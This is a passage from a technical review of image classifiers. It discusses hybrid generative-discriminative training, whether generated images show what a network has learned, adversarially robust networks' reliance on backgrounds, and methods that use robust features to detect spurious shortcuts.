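If adversarial training doesn't constrain category boundaries for images unlike photographs, a network might need to learn more about the images themselves. The earlier experiments by Golan and colleagues support this idea. On small images, classifiers that also modelled how images are distributed predicted people's choices better than those trained only to assign labels. However, the networks in such comparisons usually also differ in design, size and training data.

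Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, a study from May, varied only the training objective. They used joint energy-based models, whose class scores also define a probability for each image, and maximised

(1 − α) · log p(y | x) + α · c · log p(x)

averaged over the training data. With α = 0, the network learns only to label images (discriminative training), and with α = 1 it learns only which images are probable (generative training). The factor c rescales the second term so that both have a similar influence on the weights. They trained networks at 11 values of α and compared them with people in six tests.

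| Test | What people did | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| Small distortions | Judged which image patches look alike | 0.6 |
| Gloss | Judged how shiny rendered surfaces look | 0.5 |
| Uncertain labels | Labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, often disagreeing | 0.8 |
| Distorted photographs | Named objects, making some errors | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Shape against texture | Named objects with another object's texture | 0.5 to 0.6 |
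| Important regions | Marked the parts of a photograph that help to identify it | 0.3 |

In every test, a network that was part discriminative and part generative matched people better than a purely discriminative or purely generative one. The gloss result revises an earlier finding that a generative network matched people's judgments better than a classifier of a different design. With the design held fixed, the purely discriminative network matched those judgments better than the purely generative one.

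The purely generative network's failure is less surprising in tests that require labels, because it never learns to assign them. Chang Ortega and colleagues leave it out of one analysis of shape for this reason. The comparison between mixtures and ordinary classifiers is more important. Adding some generative training helped in all six tests, though the size of the benefit varied. On one measure of small distortions, the best mixture scored 57.5%, just below an existing classifier's 58.4%. In the test of shape against texture, the best mixtures chose the shape almost 70% of the time, well above a standard ResNet-50 but far below people's 96%.

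No single value of α was best throughout. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that less generative training works better for tasks that depend on separating categories, while people's uncertainty depends more on how unusual an image is. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. They also trained their ImageNet networks on the compressed output of an existing autoencoder instead of on pixels. The autoencoder alone matched people less well than the mixtures did, so it can't account for the whole improvement.

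None of these networks had adversarial training, and none was tested on images built to make it disagree with another network. The six tests therefore can't show whether generative training would correct the errors that Reznik and colleagues found. Dual Adversarial Training adds an energy loss to a classifier already made robust by adversarial training alone. Testing the classifiers from before and after that step on images where they disagree would show which one people agree with more often.

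## Whether generating good images shows that a classifier understands its classes

In slides on Dual Adversarial Training for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Yin and colleagues wrote that "a model that truly understands should be able to both recognize and imagine." They argue that the quality of a model's generated images shows how well it has learned the distribution of real images, and that its decisions are easier to explain if it also uses what it has learned to classify. In one of their examples, PGD alters a photograph until the network's confidence in "bullfrog" rises from 0.03 to 0.92. They take such changes as evidence that the confidence depends on what the network has learned about how bullfrogs look.

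Santurkar and colleagues made a more cautious case in 2019, pointing out that one can use a network to add a feature to a picture only if the network has learned it. Even the classifier they used as a generator, which was 45% accurate, had learned enough to make features for a thousand classes. They suggested that robustness might lead to "a more human-aligned machine learning toolkit".

In *Discriminative Score Function*, a paper on generating images from ordinary networks, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) quote the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." This makes the ability to create something necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient. A camera, for example, makes excellent pictures of zebras without understanding what a zebra is.

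"Understanding" could also mean several things: that a classifier encodes detailed information about what a class looks like, that it decides by the features people use, or that it still recognises the class when a familiar cue is missing, such as the water under a boat. Generated images are much better evidence for some of these abilities than for others.

### Pictures from ordinary CLIP models

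Even if recognisable pictures show that a robust network has learned what a class looks like, there is good reason to doubt that noise from a standard network shows it has not. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker generate natural-looking pictures from ordinary CLIP models.

CLIP turns an image and a text into vectors of 512 numbers each, and the search raises the cosine similarity between the two. The unusual part is what the search changes. Fort and Whitaker build the image I from components of different sizes:

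I = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σᵣ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ) )

Each Pᵣ is a small picture of r by r pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224, and tanh keeps the result between black and white. Each of the 100 steps works as follows:

1. Add up the components to get the current image, with a margin around the edge.
2. Make 32 copies, shift each by up to 56 pixels in any direction, and add noise.
3. Compute the gradient of the similarity over all the copies and three CLIP models.
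4. Move every component along its own gradient at the same time.

The coarse components matter because they make changes that are consistent across a patch grow much faster than pixel-sized static. If we ignore the tanh, the gradient of a coarse pixel that covers 100 image pixels is the sum of their 100 gradients, and moving the coarse pixel moves all 100 together. If each of those gradients is 0.01, the sum is 1, so the patch moves 100 times as far as it would if each pixel moved separately. If half are 0.01 and half are −0.01, the sum is 0 and the coarse pixel doesn't move.

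Fort and Whitaker also tested their method with parts left out. Changing pixels directly produced noise. Using shifts, added noise and several models without the components produced some structure but no coherent picture. They report that the components weren't enough without the shifts and added noise either. A single CLIP model was sufficient, although some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

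### What the model supplies and what the search supplies

When Fort and Whitaker asked for national flags, they got imperfect but recognisable versions of the Swiss cross and the stars of Brazil. That information must have come from CLIP, because the search's resolutions, shifts and noise contain nothing about flags. They also started from the 512 numbers that CLIP computes for a photograph, and recovered its main objects, layout and colours. The pictures' smooth patches and natural balance of coarse and fine detail owe much more to the search, because the same models give noise without it.

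Fort and Whitaker credit CLIP with a learned understanding of how scenes fit together, based on pictures of volcanoes and of Cambridge at night. But they often had to penalise similarity to the phrase "multiple exposure" to avoid overlaid pictures, and to "Optical Character Recognition" to keep CLIP from spelling out the subject instead of showing it. A score that rises when a picture contains the written word is a poor test of whether the scene makes sense. The pictures are better evidence that CLIP has learned the parts and colours of things than how they fit together. The overlapping solar dishes that Kaur and colleagues got from a smoothed classifier suggest a similar limit.

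CLIP might also be a special case, because it learns from text and from far more images than ImageNet contains. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues reported obtaining images from a standard ImageNet ResNet, DETR, which locates objects in photographs, and DINOv2, which learns without labels. They object to using images generated from class scores as evidence, because the label already specifies what to produce. Their own search uses no label, text or starting photograph.

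It relies on a trace that training leaves in the weights θ. If training includes weight decay of strength ρ and has settled down, the average gradient of the loss L over the training images balances the decay:

∇L(θ) + ρθ ≈ 0

The average gradient therefore points along −θ. Lee and colleagues start from noise and give the network two altered copies of the current image. They compute a loss that measures how differently the network represents the two copies, then take the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights. They change the pixels to align that gradient with −θ. Roughly, they look for an image that would change the weights as a typical training image does.

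The ResNet gave object-like patterns, DETR gave scenes with several object-like regions, and DINOv2 gave broader natural structure. Adding a classifier's gradient also let the researchers choose the class, even when both networks were standard ResNets. The derivation is loose because the weights balance the gradient of the original training loss, while the search uses a different loss. Requiring altered copies to match may also favour natural-looking images on its own. Still, the experiment suggests that standard training on ImageNet leaves more visual knowledge in a network than plain class-score pictures reveal.

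Robust models can also depend on the search method to produce good pictures. In *CLIPAG* (2023), Ganz and Elad fine-tuned CLIP's image network adversarially, then made pictures from text by following its gradients. According to *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), these pictures are often unrealistic and depend heavily on averaging over many altered views. Ganz and Elad called ordinary CLIP's gradients "completely meaningless", which looks too strong now that Fort and Whitaker have made pictures by summing such gradients over patches and shifted copies.

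Recognisable pictures are therefore good evidence that a network has learned how a class looks, but a network that produces only noise may have learned this too. This weakens the claim that robust training creates the features in the pictures, since a standard network may already contain many of them. Robust training clearly makes it harder for a search to raise a class score without using those features. To show that it also adds features, one would have to run the same assisted search on standard and robust versions of one network and find features that only the robust version can produce.

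### From making a feature to deciding by it

Yin and colleagues' argument holds only if classification draws on the same knowledge as generation. Using one network for both tasks doesn't guarantee this, because the image energy helps shape the pictures but isn't used to choose the label.

Their slides list other networks trained both to classify and to generate images. One of them, EGC, has an FID of 6.05 on ImageNet, better than the purpose-built generator BigGAN-deep's. It labels 78.90% of unaltered photographs correctly but only 13.56% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 3. On CIFAR-10, a network called SADA-JEM has an FID of 9.41 and an accuracy of 95.5%, which falls to 31.93% under attack. Changes that people would barely notice often alter these networks' labels, so a network can evidently generate good images while classifying by features that people don't use.

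A second difficulty is that a synthesised picture shows how a network responds to that picture, and photographs may affect it differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built an extreme example. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and trained a detector whose output e is 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesised images. They then wired up a new unit that in effect computes

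A = ReLU( D − k·e ) + ReLU( F − k·(1 − e) )

where k is a large number. For a photograph, the first term is 0 and A equals F, so the unit responds to feathers. During synthesis, the second term is 0 and A equals D, so the search draws a doughnut. When they did this to the whole last layer of an Inception network, every class got the wrong picture, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

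Such a circuit has to be built deliberately, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined unmodified networks. If a synthesised image of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They found that the networks processed synthesised images along largely different paths from photographs, and concluded that the synthesised images do not explain how networks process photographs.

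That conclusion is about standard networks, and the evidence for robust ones is more encouraging. Engstrom and colleagues found that the photographs that produced the highest values of a given activation contained the same pattern as the synthesised image. But Feather and colleagues showed that people still find metamers from the late layers of robust networks harder to recognise than photographs, so the match with human perception is incomplete. A picture from a robust network is best treated as a hypothesis about how the network decides, to be checked with photographs.

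### Reliance on backgrounds

Robust networks also use features that people can see but would not want a classifier to depend on. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) compared standard ResNets with 20 adversarially trained ones, half trained with ℓ2 attacks and half with ℓ∞ attacks.

One test used about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with the outline of each object marked, from *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022). Noise on the object should harm a good classifier more than noise on the background. As the training budget grew, noise on the background became more harmful relative to noise on the object. In a similar test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, this happened with ℓ2 training but not with ℓ∞ training.

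Another test used images of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. When the backgrounds came from random classes instead of the object's own class, a standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and one with an ℓ2 training budget of 5 lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than the standard networks.

This may seem odd, since robust training is supposed to remove misleading cues. Moayeri and colleagues explain it with a linear model with weights θ, for which the worst change of size ε increases the error by

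ε · ‖θ‖\*

where ‖θ‖\*, as in the theorem of Lunk and colleagues, is the length for ℓ2 attacks and the sum of absolute values for ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose that one input describes the object and another describes the background, and that both equal the label in the training data. The weights (1, 0) use only the object and have length 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) fit just as well and have length 0.71, so an ℓ2 attack does less damage if the model also uses the background. An ℓ∞ attack does equal damage in both cases, because both sums are 1. But if the background input is three times as large, the weights (0, ⅓) fit the data with a sum of only ⅓, and ℓ∞ training favours the background too.

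A field of grass is a robust feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition because it helps predict the label and an attacker who can make only small changes to the image can't remove it. The definition doesn't require a feature to be part of the object.

The size of the effect in real networks is less certain. The ℓ2 network that lost 18.9% was also much less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs than the standard one (56.1% against 75.8%), and a weak classifier may lean on context for that reason alone. The theory treats object and background as separate inputs. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found exceptions by training linear models on artificial data. With ℓ∞ attacks, reliance on the misleading feature could fall if its link to the label was only moderately strong, or if the genuine feature separated the classes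 more easily. The case for greater reliance on backgrounds is therefore strongest for ℓ2 training. (The classifier that linked horses to blue sky was an ℓ∞ network, so a single failed edit needn't follow the average.)

ℓ2 training is also the kind behind the best-known pictures from robust classifiers, and this is less of a coincidence than it looks. Most photographs of boats contain water, so a good generator should usually draw water around a boat. Knowing how a class normally appears includes knowing its normal surroundings, and the same knowledge can mislead a classifier.

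### Finding shortcuts with robust features

A mistake that shows up in a picture is at least one that somebody can notice. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, turned this into a method for debugging any classifier:

1. Run the photographs of one class through a robust ResNet-50 and record its representation of each.
2. Select the 20 activations that are most informative about whether the classifier under inspection gets a photograph wrong.
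3. Fit a small decision tree that uses these activations to separate photographs with high and low error rates.
4. Show a person what each activation in the tree responds to, using photographs, heatmaps, and altered photographs in which a search has exaggerated the feature.

A standard ResNet-50 mislabelled 30.9% of purses. It mislabelled 41.8% of those for which an activation that responds to buckles was low, and this group contained 64% of the mislabelled purses. The network's "Rhodesian ridgeback" predictions were wrong 20.9% of the time overall and 31.8% of the time when an activation for dog collars was low.

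In a survey with 1,200 of these visualisations, 43% of answers named the heatmaps as the most useful part, 18% the exaggerated photographs and 32% both. Synthesis therefore helped, but wasn't the main source of insight. In a separate study, ten of 14 machine learning practitioners could describe the features behind both groups of errors they inspected, and the other four could do so for one group. However, the link between these features and the error rates is a correlation. Purses without buckles might be harder to recognise for some other reason, such as an unusual shape.

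Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, added the check with photographs that this kind of evidence needs. They split a robust network's score for class k into parts:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant

Each α_l is the contribution of one of the main ways in which the class's training photographs differ from one another inside the network. Researchers started from a plain grey image and changed it by at most 30 in ℓ2 distance to raise one α_l at a time. One image for "hummingbird" showed a bird feeder and no bird. If the network confidently assigned such an image to the class, they marked the feature as suspect. One person took about 13 hours in total to inspect ten features for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. After a second person checked the findings, 322 suspect features remained, in 233 classes.

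Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained a suspect feature but not the object. The robust network and three standard ones labelled feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They also labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a class for bees. The synthesised pictures had correctly indicated how several networks would classify photographs. This is good evidence that a robust network's pictures can reveal the features it relies on, including, as here, features that are not part of the object.

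Since standard networks make the same mistakes, Neuhaus and colleagues mainly blame the training photographs. They also measured how well a network separates photographs of a misleading feature from real members of the class, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.630, and three standard networks trained on the same 1,000 classes scored between 0.803 and 0.882. The gap probably overstates the harm from robust training, because the standard networks were newer and far more accurate, and the researchers had used the robust network to help choose the test photographs.

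Knowing which parts of the score are faulty also lets researchers correct it. Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted each misleading part's contribution whenever it was positive, so a feeder could no longer count as evidence for a hummingbird. Without retraining, the robust network's result rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.6 points.

### Recognising a class without its usual cues

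A classifier can rely on a sensible feature and still fail when that feature is absent. Many purses have a buckle, for example, and people may well use it to recognise them too, but a classifier that relies on the buckle can fail on a purse without one. Singla and colleagues call such features overemphasised. Generated images show little about how a network performs without these features, because raising the score for "purse" tends to add the cues that count most. A convincing image of a purse with a buckle is no evidence of how the network classifies purses without one.

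Tests with altered or unusual photographs are more direct. Moayeri and colleagues compared robust and standard networks on two sets. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and similar damage, which affects objects and backgrounds alike. ObjectNet contains household objects that people photographed at home from odd angles and in unusual places, so the objects are intact but many familiar cues are gone. Because robust networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs, the fair comparison is the share of that accuracy each network keeps. Robust and standard networks kept about the same share on ImageNet-C, but robust networks kept a smaller share on ObjectNet.

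They found the same weakness with Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures in which 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. They kept each network's representation fixed and trained only a new final layer. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than their standard counterparts when the bird and the background didn't match. Because the new layer learned from biased pictures, this test measures how readily a classifier built on each representation learns to rely on the background. A final layer trained on balanced pictures might do better. The ability to generate good images gives no reason to expect a classifier to be accurate without familiar cues, and ℓ2-trained networks, which are among the better generators, seem to do somewhat worse than standard ones in that situation.
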